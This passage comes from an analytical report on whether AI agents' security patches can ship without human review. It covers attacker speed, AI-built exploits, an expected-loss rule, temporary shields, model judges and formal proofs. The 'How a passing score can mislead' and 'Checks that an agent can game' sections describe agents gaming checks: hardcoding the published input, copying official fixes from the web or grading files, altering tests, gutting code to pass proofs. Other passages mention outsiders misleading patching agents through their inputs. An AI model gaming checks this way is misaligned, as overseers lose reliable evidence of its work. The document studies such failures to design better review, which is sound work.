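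TRM's list is a good model because anyone can check whether a change belongs on it. A rule such as "low-risk changes only" would leave the agent to judge the risk. But even short, familiar changes can do harm. A new outbound connection, for instance, could give an intruder a way to take data out. An organisation therefore needs evidence about whether the listed changes are safe, as well as about how accurately the agent follows the list.

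None of these accounts clearly describes an organisation that merges agent-written security fixes without any human approval, though OpenAI's wording leaves that possible for minor fixes. Bots that merge routine dependency updates differ because they usually install a fix that someone else has written and released.

### Whether evidence or workload decides

The main objection to a staged handover is that organisations may drop reviews because they are short of time and then call it the next stage. Agents write patches faster than people can read them, so the queue of unreviewed patches grows. The managers who decide whether the agents are reliable enough for less review are often also responsible for clearing that queue.

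Pressure to hand over approval is already visible. Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 stable releases combined. AI drafts fixes and tests for Chrome, but engineers still review the changes. At Cloudflare, a bug-finding harness and a second source had produced 7,245 issues for engineers to handle, and the company reports that the bottleneck has moved from finding bugs to reviewing and landing fixes. For a typical repository, its agents need about 14 hours to find some 80 bugs and open pull requests for them. Fixes for the ten or so most serious bugs then take five days to reach live systems, and the rest take 15 to 20 days. Those days include a cautious rollout as well as review, but a manager who wants faster fixes will try to shorten them first.

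Published plans also emphasise workload. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that simply producing more findings that need human validation is an "anti-goal". That is reasonable, but a company can reduce human work without showing that the work was unnecessary. OpenAI suggests in its playbook that organisations measure whether the system can grow without a matching growth in human effort, but a team could meet that target by skipping reviews. OpenAI also suggests measuring whether deployed fixes work without breaking services, but the playbook doesn't set an error rate at which people could stop approving code.

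Google's announcement has a similar gap. Kilian and Ingram tie the engineers' review to the beta phase but don't say what results would justify ending it. TRM allows automatic merging if the tests pass. That may be enough for a formatting change, but the studies in the first section found many security patches that passed their tests and were still wrong.

Handing over approval also removes some of the evidence for the next decision. While people read every patch, their rejections provide a running estimate of how often the agents fail. Once people stop, the organisation sees only the failures that cause visible trouble, so the agents' record may seem to improve simply because fewer failures are found. The organisation can avoid this by having people keep reading a random sample, but a busy team will be tempted to cut that work.

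Supporters can reply that poor results have sometimes held automation back. OpenAI paused the automatic assignment of findings until its agents got better at recognising duplicates. It also kept them from reopening tickets automatically while it worked out how to account for deployment delays. But both cases involved tickets rather than code, and waiting did little harm. A company with thousands of unpatched flaws and too few reviewers would find it much harder to wait.

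Supporters can also answer that requiring approval doesn't remove the pressure. A maintainer with 80 patches to approve by Friday will skim most of them, and the record will still show a named person's approval on each. A staged plan at least shows which patches nobody has read and gives reviewers more time for the others.

If reviewers approve patches without reading them, that is a good reason not to pretend that every approval involves a careful review, but it doesn't show that the unread patches are safe. To show that, an organisation would have to set an acceptable error rate before the queue builds up and keep checking a sample of patches afterwards. It would also help to leave the decision to hand over approval to someone who isn't responsible for clearing the backlog, and to restore full review if the error rate rises.

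## The case that attackers' speed will force the change

A company that takes two days to approve a security patch leaves its machines vulnerable for two more days. The delay mattered less when attackers usually needed weeks to turn a published fix into an exploit, a working attack on machines that lack the fix. If attackers need only an hour, waiting for approval may be riskier than installing a patch that could be wrong. On this view, organisations will have to give up human sign-off even if the agents' track record never justifies it.

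Google has come close to saying that attackers' speed will force the change. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, as saying "we will have to embrace agentic defence" or risk falling behind. It also reports Google's view that defending at human speed against machine-speed attacks isn't feasible. Google has a commercial interest in this view, since its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes its own AI-based defence service.

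### From published fix to working exploit

The Drupal project, which makes open-source software for running websites, announced that it would publish a fix for a serious flaw on 20 May 2026. Researchers at the security company Miggo waited for the patch, then used Anthropic's Claude to write an exploit. They had a working one 51 minutes after detecting the patch, for less than $10 in model fees, according to The DropTimes' *Miggo Reports 51-Minute AI Exploit Test for Drupal CVE-2026-9082*. Claude got stuck at one point and a researcher had to step in. Itai Goldman, Miggo's chief technology officer, estimates in SC Media that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

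Real attackers appear to have taken longer, though earlier attempts may have gone unnoticed. Drupal (2026) reported exploit attempts at 04:30 UTC on 22 May, about 47 hours after Miggo detected the patch. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities the same day, according to CipherWatch's *Drupal SA-CORE-2026-004* (2026).

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic's own researchers (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gave several Claude models 18 published fixes for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, built working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, publishes fixes in its source code before it ships them to users, so the first exploit would have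 been ready 18 days before the patched version came out. Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available model that the researchers ran without its safeguards, built two.

Windows is a harder target because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Mythos Preview still turned eight of 21 Windows fixes into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. With Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

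Both tests cover only one step of an attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the engine alone, not the full browser, and the Windows ones are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. A real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

Anthropic's restrictions on access to Mythos Preview give defenders only limited protection. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, used Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

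### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2026 Google reported finding an automated attack system on a server left open to the internet. The system, which Google's researchers call exploit_agent, built attacks from published security fixes and launched them at websites that had not updated. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, it ran round the clock and launched attacks without human approval. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, said this was the first case her team had identified of an attacker using language models for every step from finding the flaw to breaking in.

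The server also held data stolen from victims, and its records suggested that the attacker was interested in French media and education websites. But Google has not disclosed how many organisations the attacker broke into. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not establish that an exploit written by the system led to the theft. The discovery is good evidence that attackers have started to work this way, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

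The damage is clearer in the August attacks on PaperCut, software that offices use to manage printers. Security researchers used AI to build working attacks within a day of the flaws becoming public. Hindustan Times reports that four days after the disclosure, a security firm saw an attacker, probably using AI, hitting hundreds of organisations.

In October, details of a flaw that let outsiders take control of servers running PHP, a programming language behind tens of millions of web applications, became public before the official fix. Organisations had 18 hours' notice of the patch. More than 12 hours before it was due, somebody accidentally released a video demonstrating the flaw, according to Hindustan Times. A security company then published its own version of the fix six hours before the official release. Governments advised organisations to take affected systems offline, and several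 European government websites went offline.

Operators could not have avoided this by dropping their own approval, because they had no official patch to install. PHP's developers could have released the fix without notice, but The DropTimes' *Drupal Security Advisories Highlight Need for AI Code Governance* credits Drupal's advance warning with giving site owners time to prepare.

### Why public records show no acceleration

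Public records do not show that AI has already made attackers much faster in general. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from researchers at NIST and two universities, compared two dates for each exploited flaw: when it entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (its CVE record) and when CISA listed it as exploited. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the CVE record, the median gap was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. Each year, CISA listed 24 to 30% of these flaws on or before the day of the record. Public exploit code appeared more slowly in 2026, a median of five days after the record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

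Other measures seem to give a different result. Mandiant, now part of Google, reports that the average time from a patch to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 is minus seven days, meaning that the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch. Most of the fall came before language models were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't be the main cause. Attackers who strike before a patch exists also can't have learned about the flaw from it.

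Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Some of that change is in volume. Hindustan Times reports that Google counted almost twice as many newly disclosed flaws in August 2026 as in January, and a similar rise in attacks that used them. The median time to exploit a flaw would stay the same if attackers exploited twice as many but still took three days over each.

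The demonstrations and the CISA records can both be right, because the demonstrations measure how quickly a flaw can be exploited, while CISA lists a flaw only once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Miggo needed 51 minutes to exploit the Drupal flaw, but CISA listed it two days after the patch, a delay that would have been unremarkable in 2022. If attackers exploit a flaw on the first afternoon and a victim notices three days later, CISA's records will show a delay of at least three days. Attackers could therefore have become much faster within those first few days without changing the median. The 2026 figure also covers only flaws published up to mid-July, before the PaperCut attacks, the PHP leak and Google's discovery.

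Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have absorbed more findings without slowing down, or that attackers don't yet use these systems on a large scale or in ways the catalogues capture. They say one cannot yet tell from the records which explanation is right. Attackers might have practical reasons to hold back. According to Google, automated tools generate traffic that investigators can spot, and language models sometimes invent details or even targets. In the days after the PHP fix, people posted hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work.

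But a stable median of two to five days is already shorter than many organisations take to install a patch. Even Cloudflare, an unusually capable company, needs five days to get fixes for its most serious bugs into live systems. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only about a quarter of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. The argument for moving faster would therefore hold even if AI had not changed attackers' behaviour.

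### Which approvals the argument reaches

The argument from speed is strongest for approvals that come after a fix is public. While a vendor reviews a patch in private, attackers can't learn anything from it, and another two days of review mainly adds the risk that someone else finds the same flaw. In the Firefox test, the exploits relied on the gap between publishing a fix and releasing it to users. Approving the code faster would not have shortened that gap, and merging it without review would have given attackers more time if Mozilla had kept the same release dates.

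However, private review has become less safe. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held unknown flaws each year. But in October 2026, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and exploitation attempts began before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. Many open-source projects also review code in the open, so an attacker may be able to read a patch before anyone approves it.

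Operators have the strongest reason to stop approving patches themselves, since they rarely read the code. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, asks organisations to fix known, actively exploited flaws on internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible, which is too soon to wait for a weekly approval meeting. Xiao and colleagues want defenders to deploy patches faster, and Lbath and colleagues advise operators to apply updates by default, but neither group recommends merging AI-written patches that nobody has read.

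Faster approval would not help machines that no longer receive patches. The refrigeration company Danfoss said most of its systems that failed during cyberattacks on French supermarkets in October were older models of this kind.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 a series of outages disrupted people's work, travel and access to bank accounts. The causes remain unclear, but cybersecurity experts and US officials think hurried patching was probably a major factor, according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age*. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption". That month Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

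Yuval Itzchakov, chief technology officer of the security company A Security, said emergency patches are risky because they change parts of a system that everything else depends on, such as the operating system's kernel, and because companies often install them within hours, without the full testing cycle. His explanation fits the timing of the outages, but nobody has publicly traced them to particular patches or established whether AI wrote those patches.

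Even if bad patches did cause the outages, a person reading the code might not have prevented them. Itzchakov blames missing tests, and an organisation can keep its tests and staged rollout after it drops human sign-off. The outages are a reason not to drop all three at once to save time. Failures also do more harm when thousands of organisations install the same bad update on the same day, because a company whose bank, airline and suppliers are all down has fewer ways to work around the problem.

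### Weighing delay against defects

An organisation has to compare the harm from waiting with the harm that review would prevent. On a simple version of the rule, it should ship first and review afterwards if:

> chance of attack per day × days of review × loss from an attack × chance the patch works
>
> is greater than
>
> chance that review would catch a harmful defect × cost of that defect

The left side is the expected loss the organisation avoids by shipping now. It accounts for the chance that the patch works, because a useless patch prevents nothing. The right side is the expected loss that review avoids.

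Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has a flaw in a system that holds customer data. A successful attack has a 1% chance of happening each day and would cost $10 million. Review takes two days and has a 5% chance of catching a defect in the patch that would cost $1 million. If the patch works 90% of the time, shipping it before review avoids an expected loss of $180,000, while waiting for review avoids an expected loss of $50,000, so the company should ship first.

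If the patch works only 26% of the time, the share of clean fixes in 1Password's study of hard cases, the left side falls to $52,000, just above the right side's $50,000. Even this comparison is probably too favourable to shipping, because it keeps the chance of catching a harmful defect at 5%, and a reviewer should find more defects when the patches are worse. At 6%, the right side would be $60,000 and review should come first. Review should also come first if installing the patch would lead the company to remove other protections, because an incomplete fix would then do more harm.

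The company can also shorten the review. With the 90% patch, each day of delay costs an expected $90,000, so a review is worth the wait if it finishes within about 13 hours. With the 26% patch, the limit is about 46 hours. An organisation that takes two days might therefore do better to have a reviewer on call overnight than to drop the review.

The result depends most on the chance of attack, and 1% a day is far too high for most flaws. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck told The Straits Times that there was evidence of real attacks on 1,363 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4%. Some attacks go unnoticed, so the true share is higher. But at 1% a day for every flaw, a company would face a 2% chance of an attack on its own systems during a two-day review, which is more than the share of flaws with known attacks on anyone. If the chance is 0.01% a day (also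 an invented figure), the left side of the first example falls from $180,000 to $1,800, and the company should wait for the review.

Attackers' speed can therefore justify shipping patches before review for a small group of flaws, chiefly those on internet-facing systems that attackers are already exploiting or are likely to exploit soon. It doesn't justify dropping review for the other patches in the queue. An organisation that uses this rule also needs a person or system that can quickly estimate the chance of attack, and a wrong estimate can matter more than a mistake about the patch's quality.

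### Shields that buy time

The rule treats the chance of attack as fixed while people review the patch, but an organisation can often lower it. Goldman, whose company ran the Drupal demonstration, distinguishes between systems that are "unpatched and exposed" and those that are "unpatched and mitigated". In his example, two companies each need four days to test and install a patch. One can block access to the vulnerable part of its system within four hours, while the other leaves its system open throughout. Standard measures of patching speed would rate the two equally. He argues against both abandoning patch discipline and setting impossible deadlines.

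Cisco and OpenAI want agents to build such temporary protections. Their open-source project, Shirudo, runs small, isolated programs inside the Linux kernel that protect software without changing its source code. An agent identifies a vulnerability, writes a protective program and tests it before the system applies it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Cisco partner to fight AI bug avalanche* reports the companies' claim that in testing Shirudo detected and blocked attempts to exploit two recent flaws, in Java and PHP. The companies ran those tests on their own product, and two flaws are too few to estimate how often a protective program would fail.

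In the invented example, a shield that stops 80% of attacks lowers the daily chance of a successful attack from 1% to 0.2%. Review would still avoid an expected loss of $50,000.

| Expected loss avoided by shipping first | Patch works 90% of the time | Patch works 26% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | $180,000: ship first | $52,000: almost even |
| Shield stops 80% of attacks | $36,000: review first | $10,400: review first |

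For the better patch, review should come first only if the shield stops at least 72% of attacks and arrives quickly. If the company needs four hours to install the 80% shield and is fully exposed until then, the left side rises from $36,000 to $48,000, just below the $50,000 that review avoids. The calculation leaves out any harm the shield itself does.

A shield can be incomplete or lock out legitimate users, just as a patch can. Shirudo signs each shield cryptographically so that a machine can verify it, but a signature can't show that the shield works. A shield that leaves the program's code unchanged should at least be easier to remove than a patch.

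An organisation that lets agents install shields on their own keeps human approval for patches but gives it up for another kind of security change. That may be a good trade, because the shield is temporary and gives people more time to review the permanent fix. Goldman recommends deciding before an emergency who has the authority to apply temporary protections. For example, a security team could approve in advance any shield that only restricts access to an administration page, but require a person to approve one that might block customers' payments.

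## Whether an automated check can stand in for the reviewer

An organisation that ships patches without human review needs another way to stop bad ones. Most organisations already run automated checks on each patch, and some now also use a second model to judge it. Whether any of these can replace the reviewer depends mainly on the false-accept rate, the share of bad patches it lets through, which differs sharply between kinds of mistake. For example, a tool that catches nearly every crash can still pass a patch that locks customers out of their accounts.

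### Replays, tests and fuzzing

Replaying the proof of vulnerability is the easiest check to run, but it shows only that one known attack has stopped working. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) reports a manual review of 31 randomly chosen Linux kernel patches written by GPT-4o, an older model. All 31 prevented the crash, so all would have passed a replay. The researchers judged 10 plausibly correct. Another 7 changed the right functions without properly addressing the cause, and 14 had little in common with the developers' fix. A patch can be right without resembling the developers' fix, and newer models do better.

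A project's existing tests add less than one might expect. They catch patches that break something common, but they hardly distinguished a weaker model from a stronger one when Le and colleagues had three Claude models patch the same 112 bugs. The share of patches that passed the tests written for the real fix rose from 44% with Sonnet 4.0, the oldest of the three, to 61% with Opus 4.7, while the share that passed the projects' existing tests was 97% for Sonnet 4.0 and 95% for Opus 4.7.

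The more demanding tests don't exist yet for a new vulnerability, because developers write them along with the fix. An agent can write its own test, as Ramp's agents do, but if it has misunderstood the flaw, its test will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

Fuzzing tests a program on many automatically generated inputs. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, Codex produced patches that passed both the replay and the existing tests for 174 of the 178 vulnerabilities. Fuzzing flagged 21 of these patches. Reviewers then found 34 symptom fixes among the rest, so fuzzing caught 21 of 55 suspect patches, or 38%. For the team's own tool, it caught 23 of 46. These shares are rough because a fuzzer sometimes triggers an unrelated bug and some of the symptom fixes may be harmless.

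Fuzzing also detects only bugs that cause a visible failure, such as a crash. If a patch lets one customer of an online shop open another's order, the program runs normally, so the fuzzer misses the flaw.

### Comparing the program before and after

Another method is to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and list the differences. This would expose the over-strict PHP patch described earlier, because `range(9.9, '0')` returned a list of numbers before the patch and an error afterwards. But a security patch has to change what the program does with some inputs, and the comparison alone doesn't show which changes the owners want.

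Incomplete patches are especially likely to pass such a comparison because they change so little. The flawed patch in the image library affects only files with a long label in the header. A file with a long label in its metadata crashes both the patched and unpatched versions, so the comparison would show no difference.

Security scanners can make a similar comparison of the code itself. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) used three scanners to look for new vulnerabilities in patches for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. They kept only files in which at least two scanners reported something new, and a researcher checked each finding by hand. Across more than 20,000 bug reports, patches by Llama 3.3 added 135 vulnerabilities, compared with 12 in the developers' patches.

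Llama 3.3 is an old model, and most of these bugs had nothing to do with security. On a smaller set of 2,294 reports, the more recent GPT-5.4 nano added three vulnerabilities and the developers two, too few to show a difference. The researchers also examined four agent systems, of which OpenHands added the most vulnerabilities, 44, but 35 of them came from three bug reports.

Even Llama's 135 amount to fewer than one per 100 patches. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers discarded anything only one scanner found. In 1Password's study of difficult security flaws, about 4.5% of patches added a new flaw, while roughly half left the original one open. A scanner that looks for new vulnerabilities therefore addresses the less common problem. Sajadi and colleagues found that the risk was higher when a patch changed many files or the bug report lacked details such as steps to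 reproduce the bug. An organisation could use both signs to choose which patches a person should read.

### How a passing score can mislead

The success rates vendors quote often come from benchmarks, which are sets of known bugs on which software grades an agent's patches. An agent can pass many of these benchmarks without fixing the flaw. It can disable the feature that contains it, return early from the crashing function, or reject only the published input. In the image library, the reported file has a 200-byte label. Adding the line `if (n == 200) return;` would pass the replay and probably every existing test, but an attacker could bypass it with a 201-byte label.

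An agent can also look up the answer. Le and colleagues asked Claude Code to fix a bug in a Go compression package with web search on. The agent used its first four tool calls to search the web and found the official patch. For a bug in a program that removes dangerous code from web pages, it searched the project's version history and closely followed an earlier fix. Both patches passed the developers' tests, which can't detect copying. When the researchers let the agent read a folder that held the grading files, its changes matched the official fix exactly.

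Copying an existing fix is sensible in everyday work, but a new vulnerability has none to copy. A benchmark that allows copying overstates what an agent can do in the case that matters most. 1Password's team removed 400 patches from its results for this reason. Switching off web search doesn't prevent copying, because an agent with a shell can still download the project. *CVE-Bench*, a small benchmark of flaws in Python projects, instead gives the agent a fixed set of tools for reading, searching, editing and testing the code.

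Scores also depend on how much help the agent receives. When Le and colleagues told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test C and C++ projects, the share of patches that stopped the proof of vulnerability rose from 72% to 92%, but the share that passed the developers' tests, a stricter measure, rose only from 28% to 36%. For bugs in Go programs, showing the agent a readable proof of vulnerability raised the share that stopped the proof from 69% to 95% and the share that passed the developers' tests from 42% to 48%. Each result comes from a single run on a few dozen bugs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But a vendor could add 20 points or more to its headline rate by giving the agent such help, with little change in how many patches are correct.

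Some grading faults make agents look worse than they are. One agent correctly fixed a bug in Fiber, a framework for building websites, and also improved a test. The official tests changed the same file, so the grading software could not add them and marked the patch as a failure. According to Le and colleagues, such conflicts can affect up to 32% of the bugs in a full run.

A review of 13 existing benchmarks and datasets found that none fully cut the agent off from the internet, six kept the project's whole version history, and three accepted any patch that stopped the proof of vulnerability from working. A high score on one of those three is weak evidence of how many patches a reviewer would need to reject.

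*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made answers much harder to look up by having agents write new programs and plant flaws in them. The resulting 353 tasks covered six programming languages. Of the nine models tested, GLM-5.3 did best, at 28%. That figure can't be compared with the others because the models had to find the flaws as well as fix them, and missing any one of the several in a program counted as failure. A validator made deliberate security mistakes in the correct version of each program and admitted the task only if the hidden tests caught every one. A project could test its own checks in the same way, although planted mistakes may be easier to catch than real ones.

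### A second model as judge

Reading a patch to judge whether it fixes the cause is the part of the reviewer's work that tests do worst. Luo and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna to do this for one patch from each of the 353 tasks. In two independent calls per patch, the model received the task, the changes, the test results and a correct patch for reference, and rated the patch from 0 to 100. If the two ratings differed by more than 20 points, a security expert decided.

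The two ratings differed enough to send 41 patches to an expert, who judged 29 of them incomplete. Of 100 patches that had passed all the tests, an expert judged 8 incomplete. The true number could be higher, because the protocol sent only disputed patches to an expert. If both calls had given a bad patch 95 points, nobody would have looked at it. GPT-5.6-Luna had also powered the agents that built the tasks, the tests and the reference patches, so a misunderstanding of a flaw could have affected all of them.

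A model judge in everyday use would have no reference patch, so it would have to work out what a correct fix looks like. The model that wrote the patch had to solve the same problem and may have got it wrong.

Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark from the security company Mobb in which a model judge agreed with a careful human reading on 85% of fixes for publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. That is close to how often the security-trained students in Wang and colleagues' study agreed with one another, which was on 81% of Codex's patches and 86% of the other tool's, though the students reviewed different bugs and answered a different question.

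But you can't tell from 85% agreement how many wrong patches the judge accepts. Suppose a person reads 100 patches and finds 20 wrong. Each judge in the table agrees with that person on 85 of the 100.

| How the judge differs from the person | Wrong patches accepted | Right patches rejected | Wrong share of what it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 15 wrong patches | 75% | 0% | 15 of 95 (16%) |
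| Accepts 3 wrong patches and rejects 12 right ones | 15% | 15% | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Rejects 15 right patches | 0% | 19% | 0 of 65 (0%) |

An organisation could use the judge in the bottom row without a human reviewer if it could tolerate the rejected patches. The judge in the top row would be nearly useless. A program that approved every patch would agree with the person on 80 of the 100, or on 95 if only 5 patches were wrong. Lbath and colleagues don't report how many of Mobb's disagreements were wrong approvals and how many were wrong rejections, so readers can't work out from the 85% what would ship.

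Better evidence on automated patch review is scarce. Lbath and colleagues say that most of the existing evidence comes from the companies that built the systems, and that fixing flaws is the least measured part of the field. They rate the best systems as equal to experts at checking patches, but they base that rating on OpenAI's rollback rate, which also reflects the work of human reviewers.

### From false accepts to shipped errors

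Even with the false-accept rate, an organisation needs two more numbers to estimate how many bad patches will ship. Let *p* be the share of patches that are wrong before the check, *f* the false-accept rate, and *r* the share of correct patches that the check rejects. Of all patches, *pf* are wrong and accepted, while (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) are right and accepted. Therefore:

> wrong share of accepted patches = *pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

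noze's *Model-generated patches* puts the share of 1Password's patches that failed or added a vulnerability at 53.9%. Take 1,000 such patches, of which about 540 are wrong, and a judge that errs 15% of the time in both directions. It accepts 81 of the wrong patches and 391 of the 460 right ones. Of the 472 patches that ship, 17% are wrong.

The same judge does far better if the agent makes fewer mistakes:

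| Patches going into the check | Wrong before the check | Wrong among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable agent on easy bugs (invented) | 5% | 0.9% |
| Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the proof of vulnerability, judged by the developers' tests | 33% | 8% |
| 1Password's hard cases | 54% | 17% |
| The same cases, if a change in behaviour also counts as wrong | 74% | 33% |

A single accuracy figure for a judge therefore isn't enough to decide whether to drop human review. An organisation could reasonably trust the same judge with simple memory-safety bugs in a well-tested library but not with complicated flaws in a login system. To bring the share of accepted patches that are wrong down to 1% in 1Password's hard cases, the judge would have to accept fewer than one in every 100 wrong patches.

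Rejections also create work. With the reliable agent, the judge would reject about 185 of every 1,000 patches, and about 140 of those would be correct. If people had to read all the rejected patches, they would spend most of their time on correct ones, though they would still read less than a fifth of the total.

### When writer and judge share a blind spot

The calculation assumes that the judge is as good at catching this agent's mistakes as it was at catching those in the test sample. That assumption is weakest when the same model writes and judges. Suppose a model writes 100 wrong patches, 85 because of slips it would catch on rereading and 15 because it misunderstood the flaw. A second copy of the model, reviewing these patches, catches the 85 and accepts the 15, for a false-accept rate of 15%.

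If the organisation adds a third copy, the 15 misunderstood patches still go through. A judge whose mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's would accept only about 2 of them. In 1Password's hard cases, if each judge had a 15% error rate, adding a second judge with unrelated mistakes would reduce the share of accepted patches that are wrong from 17% to about 3.5%, while adding one that made exactly the same mistakes would leave it at 17%.

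Self-review can be even weaker than that. Coding agents usually reread and test their work before they submit it, so they have already corrected many of their slips, and the mistakes that remain are mostly ones they couldn't recognise. If only the 15 misunderstood patches reach the judge, it accepts all of them, and its false-accept rate is 100% rather than 15%. To detect this, an organisation has to test the judge on wrong patches that this particular agent considered finished, because a general collection of bad patches won't reveal it.

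One of Wang and colleagues' cases shows how such a blind spot arises. In libxml2, a library that reads structured documents, one function left the program's position marker in a bad state, a second moved the marker back too far, and a third crashed. Codex searched the code for the operation that moved the marker, found it in one place and concluded that the bug was only there. It never opened the function that had created the bad state, although the crash report listed that function's file. Its patch protected the program only in some circumstances. A second copy of Codex, reviewing the patch with the same crash report, might well start in the same place and reach the same conclusion.

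A different company's model is a better choice, but it may still share the error. In 1Password's Copy Fail test, where the reference fix was faulty, models from two companies accepted 90% of the patches that repeated its mistake. At that rate, and with 15% of correct patches rejected, the accepted patches would be slightly worse on average than the full set the judges received. One bug doesn't show how the models usually perform, but it does show that two judges aren't independent if they rely on the same wrong information.

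An organisation can gain more from a check that works differently from the AI's own testing. In Wang and colleagues' study, a fuzzer found faults in 21 patches that Codex had tested and submitted as finished, because the fuzzer's inputs didn't depend on any theory of what had caused the bug.

### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof doesn't depend on the judge's opinion. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step, so a mistaken agent can't get a false proof accepted. Until recently, such proofs took too much work for ordinary software. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

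*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem in which Claude writes the proofs. Many open-source projects already have fuzz harnesses, short programs that pass test inputs to their code. The system turns each harness into a mathematical statement that the program will not crash on any input smaller than 64 MB, and Claude tries to prove it. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and must then prove a new statement that the system generates for the patched program. The project has applied this method to 239 entry points, the places where a harness calls into the code, across 123 libraries. It produced checked proofs and found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try.

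For memory-safety bugs, a machine-checked proof is much stronger evidence than a test or a model's verdict. A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines, but nobody needs to read it because the proof checker verifies it. People still have to read the statement that Claude proved and decide whether it is the right one.

Lim and colleagues criticise OSS-Verify on this point. Their example is a library with functions to open a file, read part of it and close it. The reading function limits each request to the length of the whole file, when it should use the length that remains. If a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte file and then asks for another 40, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once before it closes the file, so the proof that the harness never crashes is valid, but an ordinary program that reads twice can trigger the bug.

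The incomplete patch in the image library could pass the check in the same way. If the harness only read headers, Claude could prove that the patched program never crashed under that harness, even though the flaw could still be reached through the metadata. Some harnesses test for more than crashes. One might compress a file and check that it decompresses to the original, and a proof would then cover that behaviour too.

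Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that make every permitted sequence of calls. They have written these harnesses for 29 libraries with the help of agents and checked the results by hand. It is harder to prove things about these harnesses, and the team has published them as a challenge for others.

Other projects have proved more properties, but for smaller amounts of code. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) reports proofs of memory safety for 259 functions in C libraries, each under a written contract that states the conditions the function requires and the results it must produce. For a few components, including an implementation of the digital-signature method ML-DSA, the researchers also proved that the code computes the right result. They warn that proofs about individual parts don't show that the parts work together as the library's users need.

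*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) uses a less demanding technique called bounded model checking, which establishes whether a program can break a rule within a set number of steps. It misses flaws that take more steps to appear. The paper also notes that AI-written code often comes without any rules to check, so its agents have to infer them. An agent that infers a rule from faulty code may write the fault into the rule.

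Proof can therefore replace some of the reading, provided that someone has approved the statement being proved. For memory safety, where the rule is the same in every program, one person might approve a good harness once and rely on it for hundreds of later patches. An online shop's permissions are much harder, because somebody has to write down who may see which orders, and that rule changes with the business. OSS-Verify also models only single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that most PCs and phones don't use, so its proofs apply to a different compiled version of the program from the one most people install.

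### Checks that an agent can game

An agent that has to pass a check may find a way to pass it without doing the work. For example, the easiest way to prove that a program never crashes is to remove most of what it does. OSS-Verify discourages this by penalising patches and giving extra credit when Claude proves which inputs a patch affects. It also logs and audits every patch, so even a system built on proofs examines the changes separately.

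Several of the benchmarks that Le and colleagues reviewed run a project's tests after the agent has had the chance to change or delete them. The researchers recommend grading in a separate environment that the agent can't read or alter.

Locking everything can leave an agent stuck, as *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes. The team at first stopped its agent from changing the intermediate statements it had written on the way to a proof, and the run stalled, partly because some of those statements were false. The team then let the agent correct them but kept the program, the public contracts and the trusted library fixed, so the agent could repair its own reasoning without changing what it had to prove.

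Outsiders can also mislead patching agents through the inputs the agents read, according to research that Sajadi and colleagues cite.

Even an honest agent can get a wrong patch past a check by trying often enough. Suppose it can't fix a bug, and a judge accepts 15% of wrong patches. If the judge's errors are independent across attempts, the chance that it accepts a wrong patch is 28% within two attempts and 80% within ten. Hard bugs need the most attempts, so they are the most likely to end with a wrong patch that passed. An organisation can limit this by sending the bug to a person after two rejections and by recording how many attempts each accepted patch took.

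## What human review catches and what it misses

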